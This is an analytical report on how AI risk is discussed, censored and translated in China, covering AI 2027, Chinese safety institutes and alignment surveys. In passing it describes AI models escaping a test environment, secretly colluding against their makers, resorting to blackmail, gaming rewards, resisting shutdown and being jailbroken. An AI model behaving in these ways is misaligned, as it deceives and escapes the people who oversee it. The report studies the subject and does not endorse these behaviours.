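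Searches found no case in which a platform or an official removed a post because it discussed human extinction or loss of control of AI. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because the CAC publishes only a handful of examples out of tens of thousands, chosen to teach a lesson, and platforms delete far more without announcement. An author whose article on AI risk disappeared might not know why, or might not want to draw attention to it.

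Censors do remove some writing about AI. The censored articles that Yaqiu Wang lists include calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools. These articles all criticize conditions or policies in China, which a warning about an American company's AI doesn't do.

Published posts are better evidence of what is allowed. In July 2026, Zhejiang Propaganda (浙江宣传), an account run by the propaganda department of Zhejiang's provincial Party committee, wrote that loss of control over AI was no longer science fiction. It described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of humans to three-year-olds whom an adult can easily manipulate, and asked whether people could still stay in control.

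A WeChat blog from the same Party committee had attacked Hu Chenfeng's videos the year before, according to Index on Censorship. Provincial propaganda officials would be very unlikely to help police negative emotions and then publish such a warning if the topic were banned. However, the AI in their example is American, and they credit a model from the Chinese company Zhipu with helping to contain it. The article shows that officials allow discussion of loss of control, but not that they would allow the same story about a Chinese system.

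### Three sample posts

No official has published a decision on posts like the three below, so what follows is reasoning from the texts of the rules.

**A technical explainer on alignment.** Suppose a student writes a Zhihu answer on why the program in the boat-racing game went round in circles, inventing no disaster and naming the researchers. None of the rules gives a good reason to remove it. A Bilibili video would need a label, probably "personal opinion" for the student's own explainer or "reposted" for a subtitled foreign lecture. Animations made with AI would need the AI label. An explainer that also discussed how a system might resist being switched off would probably still be safe from removal.

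Suppose a newsletter predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2030. The law against false reports of disasters is a poor fit, because a forecast doesn't claim that a disaster has already happened. Whether the newsletter is "promoting fear and anxiety" depends largely on its presentation. A calm article that cites Hubinger and gives the other side resembles none of the rule's examples, but the same forecast from a fake insider selling a survival course resembles several. Advice to stop studying because everyone will soon be dead would bring the article close to another example, "education is useless". The maker of an AI-generated video of robots attacking Shanghai could be arrested if it were posted as news.

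**A scenario in which Chinese AI betrays the Party.** Suppose a blogger translates the passages of *AI 2027* in which a Chinese system makes a deal with an American one without its makers' knowledge. The blogger labels the translation as fiction and cites the original, so it satisfies the rules on sources and labels. It is still the most likely of the three to be deleted. The 2021 rules require platforms to follow "correct guidance of public opinion", the Party's phrase for keeping public discussion in line with its aims. A story in which the Party loses control of its own technology, or faces a coup, is hard to reconcile with that, so a moderator could delete it without having any view on AI.

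The published material fits this order fairly well. Explainers and extinction warnings are easy to find. Passages about the Party's downfall are rare, though Liu Wei's blog and the Juejin summary include some.

### Who is responsible for the omissions

The rules alone can't show who removed China from Chinese versions of *AI 2027* or the Communist Party from Amodei's essay. Five explanations are plausible, and each should leave a different pattern.

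| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| State order | Most outlets drop the same passages at the same time, and official media avoid them too |
| Platform filter | The same words disappear from everything on one platform but survive on others |
| Editor's caution | Outlets with the most to lose cut the most, each in its own way |
| Author's self-censorship | Individuals skip or disguise the passages they think are risky, and some admit it |
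| Readers' lack of interest | Writers drop dull or difficult passages, political or not, and keep what Chinese readers care about |

A state order about AI forecasts is the worst explanation for the cuts. Most of Duff's sources on *AI 2027* kept the competition with China, so any such order would have been very poorly enforced. A censor with instructions about Amodei's essay would probably not have let Wallstreetcn keep his suggestion that dictatorship may become unacceptable. A general instruction not to print attacks on the Party would explain the cuts much better, but it would not be about AI.

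The campaigns can't explain the earliest omissions either. AI Era published its timeline in April 2025, more than five months before the campaign against negative emotions. Amodei's essay came out in January 2026, after the campaign had formally ended, although writers may still have remembered what happened to Hu and Zhang.

A platform filter also does not easily explain AI Era's article, because China was missing from its timeline on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper. Someone removed China before the text reached Sina Finance and The Paper, and probably before it reached WeChat. Zhihu had no general ban on the subject either, since users there argued about chip controls and Taiwan. A filter for the Party's name is more plausible and would explain why the headhunting firm replaced "CCP" in Amodei's passage, but a cautious employee who expected a filter would make the same change.

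The explanation that editors were being cautious fits the large outlets best. AI Era, which has a large business to protect, removed all mention of China, while Wallstreetcn removed only mentions of the Party. The two companies seem to have judged the same risk separately, as Article 16 requires.

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, cut short his description of communism because he worried about the censors, which is the one piece of direct evidence that individuals censor themselves. Self-censorship also explains why 7okis skipped the protests in *AI 2027*, and perhaps why Liu Wei used a nickname for China.

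Lack of interest explains more of the omissions than people usually recognize. AI Era dropped harmless chapters on alignment along with those on China, and 7okis left out the whole extinction ending. But lack of interest can't explain Wallstreetcn's version, because deleting a name from a long translation saves almost no space, and Chinese readers would surely be curious about Amodei's view of their government. The Zhihu thread also shows that how a forecast portrays China is one of the things they care about most.

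Most of the political omissions therefore probably came from editors and authors. The state still bears some responsibility, because an editor who removes the Party's name without an order is responding to rules the state wrote and penalties it imposes. Researchers could test this directly by submitting versions of the same article, with different passages left in, to several platforms and recording which versions they accept. Researchers abroad would have to consider the risk to the Chinese account owner, whom the rules would hold responsible.

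*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* also attributes the omissions mainly to self-censorship. It suggests that officials may have left the subject alone because few people were reading about it, since the state concentrates on censoring posts that could mobilise a crowd. That was a reasonable explanation in 2025, but by September 2026 warnings about extinction had reached large Chinese newsletters and news sites with no visible response from the censors, so audience size is unlikely to be the whole reason. Warnings about laboratories in San Francisco also give Chinese readers little to protest about at home.

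### Censorship as a signal

The same study proposed in 2025 that foreign analysts could use censorship to judge whether Beijing takes the race to superintelligence seriously. If Chinese leaders came to see AGI as critical to national security, the researchers expected censors to block foreign forecasts more consistently, especially those that show China as a rival, and to control domestic discussion more tightly, accepting fewer storylines. They also expected official messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions. They added that continued openness might mean the leadership had other priorities.

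Foreign forecasts have not become noticeably harder to find. Chinese versions of Amodei's essay and Coxon's warnings circulated widely. Writers removed or blurred what Amodei wrote about the Communist Party, but they had treated *AI 2027* much the same way nine months earlier. The record contains no evidence that blocking has become more consistent. Regularly checking whether the *AI 2027* website still opens in China would be an easy way to monitor this.

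The domestic discussion is also divided, although suspicion of American motives is common. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a WeChat article that the business site Huxiu republished, describes both terror and optimism about AI as products that lobbies buy from online creators. But 凤凰网科技's *科技巨头向你兜售AI末日或AI助手，别忘了他们都在做生意* (2026) concludes that commercial motives don't make either side's arguments irrelevant, and 字母AI took Coxon's reasoning seriously in the same month. The suspicion also has foreign sources. Huxiu's article starts with a video by the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, and 凤凰网科技's summarises material from the American site Business Insider.

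This prediction has at most partly come true. Official messages about AI have appeared, and Zhejiang Propaganda praised Zhipu's model. But the government's August 2025 plan is about using AI widely rather than building superintelligence first, and Beijing was promoting AI long before April 2025.

A more basic problem with the proposal is that official concern about a race could lead to less censorship. A government that wanted its engineers to hurry might be happy to let them read that Americans expect superintelligence in 2027. Censorship can also increase for unrelated reasons. In 2026 Chinese officials and platforms took action against millions of AI-related posts, but the examples officials published were mostly fake emergencies, staged family quarrels and animals doing improbable things. An analyst who looked only at the totals might have mistaken them for a sign that Beijing had started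 taking AGI seriously.

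## The translation of alignment writing into Chinese

Much of the Chinese discussion of AI risk starts from English texts, so people who read only Chinese depend on what others choose to translate. Publishers, institutes and volunteers have all translated some of these texts. The record shows roughly which translations exist, and often who produced them, but almost never how many people read them.

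An early example is Stephen Hawking's video lecture to a technology conference in Beijing in April 2017. Hawking (2017) told the audience that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. He also answered eight questions from Chinese technology leaders, scientists, investors and internet users. The science outlet Zhishifenzi (知识分子) published the speech in both English and Chinese.

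### Publishers, institutes and volunteers

| Work | What it is | Who produced the Chinese version | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* (Stuart Russell) | Book on how to keep AI under control | CITIC, a large publisher | 2020 |
| *Life 3.0* (Max Tegmark) | Popular book on the future of AI | Publisher | By 2022 |
| *The Precipice* (Toby Ord) | Book on threats to humanity's survival, including AI | Publisher | By 2022 |
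| *Alignment Newsletter* (Rohin Shah) | Weekly summaries of research | Xiaohu Zhu, a volunteer | By 2022 |
| Several works on alignment | Promotion for a lecture series | Concordia AI, a Beijing institute | About 2022 |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | Fan fiction about scientific reasoning | Unknown | By April 2023 |
| *AI 2027* | Scenario | Unknown person using Google's Gemini 2.5 | April 2025 |

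*Human Compatible* is the most useful of the books for someone who wants to understand alignment. People can rarely write down exactly what they want, so Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes machines that are unsure what people want and learn it by watching what they do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake. The Chinese edition therefore explains why AI might disobey, which AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* left out, and offers a possible solution.

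Huang Tiejun, the head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Zhang Hongjiang, its chairman, also endorsed the book's Chinese edition. Zhang discussed it with Russell at one of the country's main AI conferences. Their support would have made the subject seem respectable to Chinese engineers, but it isn't evidence of how many engineers bought the book.

Zhu's translation of the newsletter was a more specialised project. Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and it had just over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022. With so few subscribers in English, it probably had very few readers in Chinese, though a few dozen of the right researchers could still have made the translation worthwhile. The newsletter also seems to have ended, since its audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, stops at issue 173, from July 2022.

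Relying on one volunteer is risky. Zhu also ran a small alignment research group, CSAGI, at his own expense, and by April 2023 its website had been offline for some time. The translations were safer because they had moved to the newsletter's English site, but a Chinese student who didn't know of the newsletter would have had little reason to look there.

Concordia used translation to bring people to its lectures, which it describes as the first series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Shah, Tegmark, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt, and Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book about alignment. All six worked in the United States or Britain. People who read a translation could then hear an expert explain the subject. Concordia does not name the translated works or give the size of the audience in its account of the series.

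A Chinese translation of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* may exist, but the only evidence for it is one comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. Many English-speaking readers came to Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk through this story, in which Harry is a child scientist. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an April 2023 LessWrong post, the pseudonymous author Lao Mein begged people never to translate it. A commenter replied that somebody already had and that the translation had "pretty good reviews", but gave no link. If the comment is right, the translation had made so little impression that Lao Mein, who was actively looking for Chinese AI safety groups, hadn't heard of it.

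### What AI translation changed

In 2022, translating a long report into Chinese took a volunteer weeks. By April 2025, someone could have Gemini translate all of *AI 2027*. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* lists 105 views for the resulting translation and the same number for 7okis's Bilibili walkthrough, so one of the figures may be a copying error. Even ten times as many views would be tiny compared with the audience of the Zhihu thread about the same scenario.

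However easy a translation is to produce, it still needs someone to bring readers to it. AI Era's partial summary reached far more people than a complete translation by someone with no audience. All four American essays that Duff studied appear to open freely in mainland China, so readers who suspect a newsletter has cut something can check the original, using their browser to translate it.

Some individuals still publish translations, and they work quickly. Chunhao Zhang published *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), an annotated Chinese translation of a fairly technical Anthropic post on alignment training, one day after the original. The post reports that about 3 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads) of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas improved Claude's behaviour as much as 84 million tokens of scenarios staged to tempt it. Training on documents about Claude's principles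 and stories about well-behaved AI cut how often it resorted to blackmail from 65% to 19%. Zhang also translated a post on the economics of AI within a day. AI may well have written the first drafts, in which case the human contribution is choosing the posts, checking the Chinese and adding notes.

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for translators for the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everybody. MIRI expected the supplement to run to between 150,000 and 300,000 words, and the languages it sought included simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. It did not object to professionals using AI to speed up their work, but it wanted several skilled people to compare each translation with the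 original, because it didn't want to send readers to hundreds of pages that it couldn't vouch for.

The publisher supplied a translator for the book itself. MIRI (2026) reported in March that Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were out and that it expected a Mandarin edition later in the year. There was no sign of it by early December. Publishers often miss release dates, so the delay isn't much evidence of trouble with the censors.

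AI is also used to translate Chinese writing on alignment into English, and the tone can be lost. *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment (Gemini 2.5 Pro Translated Version)* is an essay by a Chinese practitioner about a professor's criticism of the term "AI alignment". The writer complains about speculators who borrow concepts to grab territory, and warns of falling further behind "the imperialist colonial powers". That may be a sincere political statement or a joke in the style of an old slogan. Someone used to Chinese internet humour could probably tell from the original, but a foreign reader would find it hard to tell from the English.

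In 2022, people who asked for a Mandarin version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course in English, were mostly referred to books, newsletters and lectures. Universities and institutes have since made their own courses. NYU Shanghai's *AI Series* includes the question of how critical AI safety is to humanity, in both English and Chinese, but also covers finance, education and law. BIMSA, a mathematics institute in Beijing, offers *Safety of Large Language Models* to graduate students and professionals who already know machine learning. The course, which BIMSA describes in English, covers false answers, attacks on models and ways of aligning models with human intentions. Its students could probably read most alignment papers in English, so the people who need translations most are undergraduates, journalists and other readers outside the field.

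### The dispute over whether to translate

Some of the people best placed to organise translations thought rushing them would be a mistake. They belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and act on them. The movement has funded much of the English-language research on AI risk, and its members argued for years about how to present their ideas in China.

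Opponents of mass translation feared a bad first impression like the one 80,000 Hours had made in English. The careers charity, part of the effective altruism movement, became known early on for telling people to take well-paid jobs and donate the money. Years later, many people still believed this was its main advice, although the charity kept denying it. In China, censorship could make such a mistake even harder to correct.

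The vocabulary alone was a reason to worry about translating effective altruism into Chinese. An early Chinese name for the movement, 有效利他主义 (yǒuxiào lìtā zhǔyì), suggests great self-sacrifice, sounds foreign and ends in the same "-ism" as a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk", 生存危机 (shēngcún wēijī), differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie game *Resident Evil*. The English books were also becoming outdated. They focused on giving to charities in Africa, although many leading members had come to care more about catastrophic risks, and foreign charities aren't allowed to raise funds in China anyway.

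These opponents wanted to start by winning over, in conversation, a few people who understood both the ideas and the country. Once the group reached about a hundred, it could write in Chinese for Chinese readers, perhaps quoting the ancient philosopher Mozi on universal concern rather than a living Australian one. It would test the material on people it knew and publish books and podcasts before short articles. The opponents argued that a committed member might put in ten times the effort of a casual one and use it ten times as well, and so achieve a hundred times as much. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in China.

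Others replied that alignment was a special case. They argued that a Chinese student who had to become interested in doing good, then in effective altruism, then in AI risk and only then in alignment research could drop out at any step. The student could see the point of the research by understanding only why AI might be dangerous and why powerful systems might arrive soon. They also considered technical material less risky than the movement's general writing, and more urgent because China had a strong AI industry but very few structured ways to learn the subject.

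The reply is convincing for technical texts. If a translator garbles the explanation of why the boat in OpenAI's racing game went in circles, someone can post a better one, and the topic doesn't test any reader's loyalties. It is less convincing for essays like Amodei's, which combine alignment with arguments about which countries should have the best AI. A reader who first encounters alignment in such an essay could easily decide that the subject is a cover for American interests, as Zhihu users did in September 2026.

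The two sides also disagreed less than they seemed to. The opponents liked long books for a small audience, a description that fits *Human Compatible*, and worried mainly about short articles for the general public. One of them later favoured faster expansion into other languages, as long as a capable team of native speakers led it. A separate objection is that if foreign donors pay for Chinese safety groups, officials may see an influence operation and turn against the whole subject. That is a stronger argument against foreign funding than against translating papers.

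Commercial newsletters have since made it pointless to delay translation. AI Era gave its readers their first impression of *AI 2027* without seeking permission from effective altruists. A careful translator can now only add a better version to the existing coverage, and that version may not catch on because coverage with dramatic headlines still has the advantage.

### Lao Mein's assessment and the replies

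Lao Mein, who wrote as a Chinese person working in China, thought that the cautious approach had failed too. Chinese effective altruists had spent more than five years trying to build a field, but Lao Mein couldn't see one. The people on their forums were mostly expatriates or lived outside the country, and they wrote in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Concordia was the only significant organisation, and Zhu's group was the only one doing technical alignment work.

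Lao Mein blamed the connection with altruism, arguing that many Chinese people find it childish to go to university to change the world and regard volunteering as a sign that your time isn't worth paying for. AI risk itself was not a strange idea in China, where people discussed it briefly and then forgot it. When Lao Mein brought it up at work, colleagues typically found it interesting and said they might change jobs if a company working on the problem paid well.

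As a remedy, Lao Mein proposed separating AI risk from effective altruism and hiring people. In Lao Mein's view, ten new graduates doing technical alignment in Shanghai would build more of a field than ten expatriates giving talks in Beijing. A salary of $50,000 to $100,000 would be high for someone with a doctorate and would give the work prestige.

One reader complained that the post offered almost no evidence and no links. The claim about the forums had especially little support. When someone asked where these forums were, Lao Mein named one invitation-only network, Tianxia, and admitted needing to "dig deeper to find native Chinese discussions". Tianxia is a network of effective altruists, so it is not representative of Chinese forums in general. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that takeover scenarios were already common before 2018 on Zhihu, which is open to anyone.

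The strongest counterexample came from a commenter who had left China in 2015. *Sanlian Life Week* (三联生活周刊), a well-known magazine, had recently interviewed the commenter about AI safety. The commenter said that the article passed 100,000 views on WeChat and drew only positive responses, and that a few readers later got in touch to ask about AI safety or effective altruism. The praise is weak evidence because WeChat account owners filter comments, and the view count may mostly reflect the magazine's usual audience. But the interview shows that a mainstream publication was willing to cover the subject and that the coverage reached people far outside Lao Mein's forums.

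Another commenter and the researcher Roman Yampolskiy had written about AI extinction risk for a Chinese academic newspaper, which approached them after they published an article in *Time*. A third commenter suggested that 看理想, a producer of audio programmes on culture, could make a series on catastrophic risks. Liang Wendao, one of its leading figures, likes to quote an old Confucian ideal about worrying before everyone else and being happy only after they are. Lao Mein replied that altruism itself was embarrassing.

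People who knew China well also disagreed with each other. One Chinese commenter expected readers to reject the stranger interests of effective altruists, such as uploading minds to computers and extending life. Lao Mein had found both much easier to sell than ending factory farming. Someone else familiar with China agreed that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story was embarrassing but also called it "glorious", and pointed out that it divides English readers just as sharply.

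A commenter with some knowledge of Communist Party slogans proposed rewriting the arguments in that style. "We do not know how to build an AI that knows human values" would become a warning that nobody can build "an AI with Chinese characteristics", and misaligned AI would join the "hostile forces". Another reader objected that officials might then picture a rival country instead of a machine that nobody controls. Lao Mein advised against trying, saying that Chinese people don't take the slogans seriously themselves. The exchange illustrates what opponents of hasty translation feared, which was that a version could sound more Chinese but lose the original argument.

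Anecdotes like these can prove that something exists, such as an interview or a research group funded by one man, but they can't establish what Chinese people in general think of altruism. Lao Mein's account drew on one person's colleagues, and everyone who replied to it could read English and already spent time on an American forum about AI risk.

The claim about technical research soon became outdated. In May 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and identified 11 key research groups in *中国人工智能安全全景报告 (State of AI Safety in China)*. They wrote the report for Concordia, which has an interest in showing that the field is growing, and they included topics such as misuse in biology that Lao Mein might not have called alignment. Still, a broader definition is unlikely to explain the whole difference between one group and 11. *What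 do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls it "quite silly" to assume that China has no conversation about the subject, and attributes that assumption to people who don't read Chinese.

The public discussion has grown as well. Duff reports that Zhihu threads on *AI 2027* reached nearly 200,000 views and those on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. Lao Mein's advice to separate AI risk from effective altruism now seems better, because the newsletters that brought these essays to a large audience covered technology and business news. Nobody has surveyed whether their readers would give up a well-paid job to work on AI risk, or would first ask about the salary, as Lao Mein's colleagues did.

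## Chinese safety researchers and institutes in the online discussion

Chinese AI safety researchers publish much of their work in conference proceedings, on code-sharing sites and in English newsletters, where few readers of a WeChat technology account would look. They address the public mostly through speeches, interviews and the occasional article. This makes it hard to tell how much they influence the discussion on Zhihu, Bilibili and WeChat, or whether the discussion influences them.

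### Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远AI), the Beijing institute that translated alignment texts to promote its lectures, has an organisation page on Zhihu and publishes articles on WeChat. But it writes its *State of AI Safety in China* reports mainly for foreigners. Its founder, Brian Tse, said on a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast that Chinese experts follow European AI law and OpenAI's alignment work every day, while foreign experts often know very little about Chinese work. The first report, from October 2023, was more than 150 pages long in English, while Chinese readers got an article.

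Tse hoped the report would encourage cooperation with China, which gave Concordia a reason to emphasise how much safety work the country does. Still, his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said on the podcast that Chinese companies had mostly been more passive than Western ones about regulating themselves on the risks of the most advanced AI. She also said leading Chinese experts expressed far more concern about those risks than the public did, though she called the data on the public weak.

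Much of Concordia's work in 2026 also appeared in English. In May, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In July, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it released a new edition of the report with an interactive website, and a second version of its platform for monitoring risks from leading models. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, though some of the increase may come from changes to the platform.

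Concordia also brings Chinese and foreign scientists together. Its July 2024 forum in Shanghai included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, along with Zeng Yi and the heads of two large Chinese laboratories. Bengio returned in 2026. Ng also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that Bengio leads. This record shows that other experts listen to Concordia, but searches turned up no figures for how many people read its Zhihu page or WeChat articles.

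### Peking University's survey

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is an English-language review of the whole field of alignment research. Most of the team worked at Peking University, and Tse and Ng were among the co-authors. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is a much shorter Chinese version for a computational linguistics conference in Taiyuan. It gives Chinese readers definitions that don't depend on how people use a word on Zhihu.

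The survey sets four aims for an aligned system, which the team abbreviates as RICE.

| Aim | Chinese term | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 鲁棒性 (lǔbàngxìng) | The system keeps to the right goal in unfamiliar or hostile conditions | A user tricks a chatbot into answering a harmful request it would normally refuse |
| Interpretability | 可解释性 (kějiěshìxìng) | People can understand the reasoning inside the system | A system deceives its testers, and nobody can see why it behaved well |
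| Controllability | 可控性 (kěkòngxìng) | People can supervise the system and correct it in time | A system resists shutdown or a change to its goals |
| Ethicality | 道德性 (dàodéxìng) | The system respects human norms and values | A system treats one group of people unfairly |

Interpretability is mainly a way of finding out whether a system has the other three properties. The definition of controllability is the most useful for reading Chinese posts because it ties the vague word 可控 ("controllable") to a specific property, which is that the system doesn't resist when people switch it off or change its goals. It doesn't specify which people should have that power.

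The survey treats the choice of values as an open problem too. Because cultures disagree, it draws on social psychology for common ground, including Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires in 20 countries, which identified ten widely recognised values. This is a very different starting point from the "core socialist values" in the CAC's standards.

**Forward alignment** (前向对齐) is the training that tries to give a system the right goals. The survey's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots:

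1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. Further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the last step, training looks for the model that maximises the average of

> r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

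Here x is the user's prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model from step 1 gives it. The second part of the formula is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and β sets its size. Without this penalty, training can find strange answers that score well only because the reward model is imperfect, much as happened in the boat-racing game.

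Forward alignment also has to prepare a system for conditions that differ from its training. The English version gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which a program is supposed to collect a coin. The program learned to run to the end of the level instead, and often ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Unlike in the boat-racing game, the reward was right, but the program still learned the wrong goal.

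**Backward alignment** (后向对齐) means checking whether the training worked and governing how people use the system. Testers might try to provoke bad behaviour or examine the system's internal workings. What they learn changes the requirements for the next round of training, so the two halves form a cycle. The survey includes government regulation in this half, so a Chinese writer who follows its usage may use 对齐 for a law as well as for a training method.

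The Chinese version discusses catastrophe openly, and its abstract quotes the 2023 statement by AI scientists and public figures that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ji and colleagues also cover the argument over open models that Zhihu users later took up, and warn that people can retrain such models to do harm. In one experiment, researchers used an open model, Vicuna, to develop text that also broke the safeguards of the closed models ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Ji and colleagues reported that most people in the field didn't yet see open models as a major risk. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so that judgement may no longer hold.

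Ji and colleagues intend the survey for beginners, though readers need some knowledge of machine learning to follow most of it. The team also runs a website with tutorials and lists of papers. Readers can send questions by email or through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the team promises to answer every message. The group also publishes data for developers. The Hugging Face page for PKU-Alignment's *Towards Safety Alignment of Text2Video Generation* lists a data set with about 83,400 entries for training safer language models.

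*Large Language Model Alignment* (Xiong, 2023), a survey published in August 2023, explained these ideas in Chinese two months before the English version of Peking University's survey came out. Xiong based the case for alignment on the familiar point that systems with very different goals would all have reason to stay switched on, and on the claim that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal.

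Not everyone has adopted the four aims. *自然语言处理 第9讲 对齐* (Wang, Zi and Liu, 2026), a lecture from a university-style course on language processing, used the simpler standard that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. It also separated understanding a user's request from respecting society's values. Students who took this course and readers of the Peking University survey might therefore have somewhat different aims in mind when they say 对齐.

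### Zeng Yi's groups and the two laboratories

Zeng Yi, one of the most prolific WeChat authors in the 2020 sample, now leads or represents several groups with similar names. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes his Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as a city-level body that appears to test Chinese models. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and three months later showed a slide at the United Nations that named another network. He has also warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause extinction.

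The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is better known for developing AI and training researchers than for safety research. Singer and two colleagues list it among the institutions that have done substantial work on safety testing. Yet one of those colleagues, Karson Elmgren, writes in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Both can be true if BAAI mostly applies tests rather than inventing methods. Searches for 2026 found no major safety publication from BAAI.

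Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, does more. Elmgren credits it with much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. In 2026 its director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new group on AI safety standards. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs include people from a police research institute and the national centre for responding to cyberattacks, so the group will probably deal with both meanings of 安全, safety and security.

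### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), lists development before safety.

The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China abroad and showed little sign of testing models itself. Its leaders have said the government supports it. The researchers find this credible but couldn't establish the exact relationship. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

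The public material about the association is also aimed at an international audience. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote about its launch in an English-language Hong Kong newspaper. In 2026 its members were easier to find than the association itself. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a first round of safety tests. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes a July forum in Shanghai for more than 300 representatives of governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society. Neither activity would be likely to make a Zhihu user aware of the association.

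### What three scientists say about AI risk

Elmgren examines the public statements of Zhou, Huang Tiejun of BAAI, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, a founder of AI research in China. He chose them because they are among the most vocal on safety, so their statements can't show what a typical Chinese AI scientist thinks.

Huang has written about superhuman AI since 2015, when he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people but admitted it might be a devil. In 2021 he and six co-authors traced the dangers of AGI to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Elmgren finds the paper confused. Consciousness seems in one place to be what lets a machine learn efficiently like a person, but in others it is what lets a machine escape control.

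Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. He later said that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. Elmgren points out that a pause would at least interrupt the development of more powerful AI. Huang has also called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted that anyone would.

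Zhou's best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The two have no common unit, so the angle depends on the scales chosen for the axes. The law is therefore better as a slogan about effort than as a test a company could pass or fail. Zhou also wants developers to "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. Elmgren examined SafeWork-R1, the model meant to demonstrate this, and found that it was trained much like other advanced models.

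Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that engineers can't reliably steer, a broader sense of "loss of control" than in *AI 2027*. He has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. But he has argued that intelligence requires some freedom from human control, so in his view a perfectly obedient machine could not be very intelligent.

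All three work in a political system that limits what they can say. Elmgren assumes they avoid contradicting the Party and accepts that prominent people sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote. But he thinks experts have considerable freedom until the leadership settles its view, and that what they choose to say in that period reveals something about what they believe. He also suspects that some scientists talk about safety to look like members of a far-sighted global elite, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it.

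Elmgren rejects the idea that the statements are mainly a show for foreigners. Most of his sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, many of them speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. This is a good argument that the statements weren't meant to deceive foreigners, but it does much less to rule out domestic motives, such as attracting funding or pleasing an official. Elmgren notes, for example, that Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safety technology.

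Institutions' spending and staffing are harder to fake than a speech. By this standard, Zhou's concern looks the most convincing, because his laboratory supports a large group of safety researchers. Huang has thought about the subject for longer, but BAAI's research doesn't reflect his call for equal investment. That could mean he isn't sincere, or only that he can't persuade those who set the budget.

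### Researchers who write for the public

Researchers do write for the public, and they were the largest group of authors in the 2020 sample of WeChat articles on AI ethics. Elmgren argues that for Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI, scientists like Huang and Zhou are among the most prominent domestic voices on how it will affect society. Some are blunt. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a 2024 conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

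Ng's account of the change since 2016 also suggests that experts helped make the subject respectable. She said on the podcast that Chinese experts once discussed these risks fairly little, and that some media mocked the worry as "AI threat theory". By 2024 the discussion had become much livelier. But ChatGPT's release during that period also gave people a reason to talk about AI, so the change wasn't due to experts alone.

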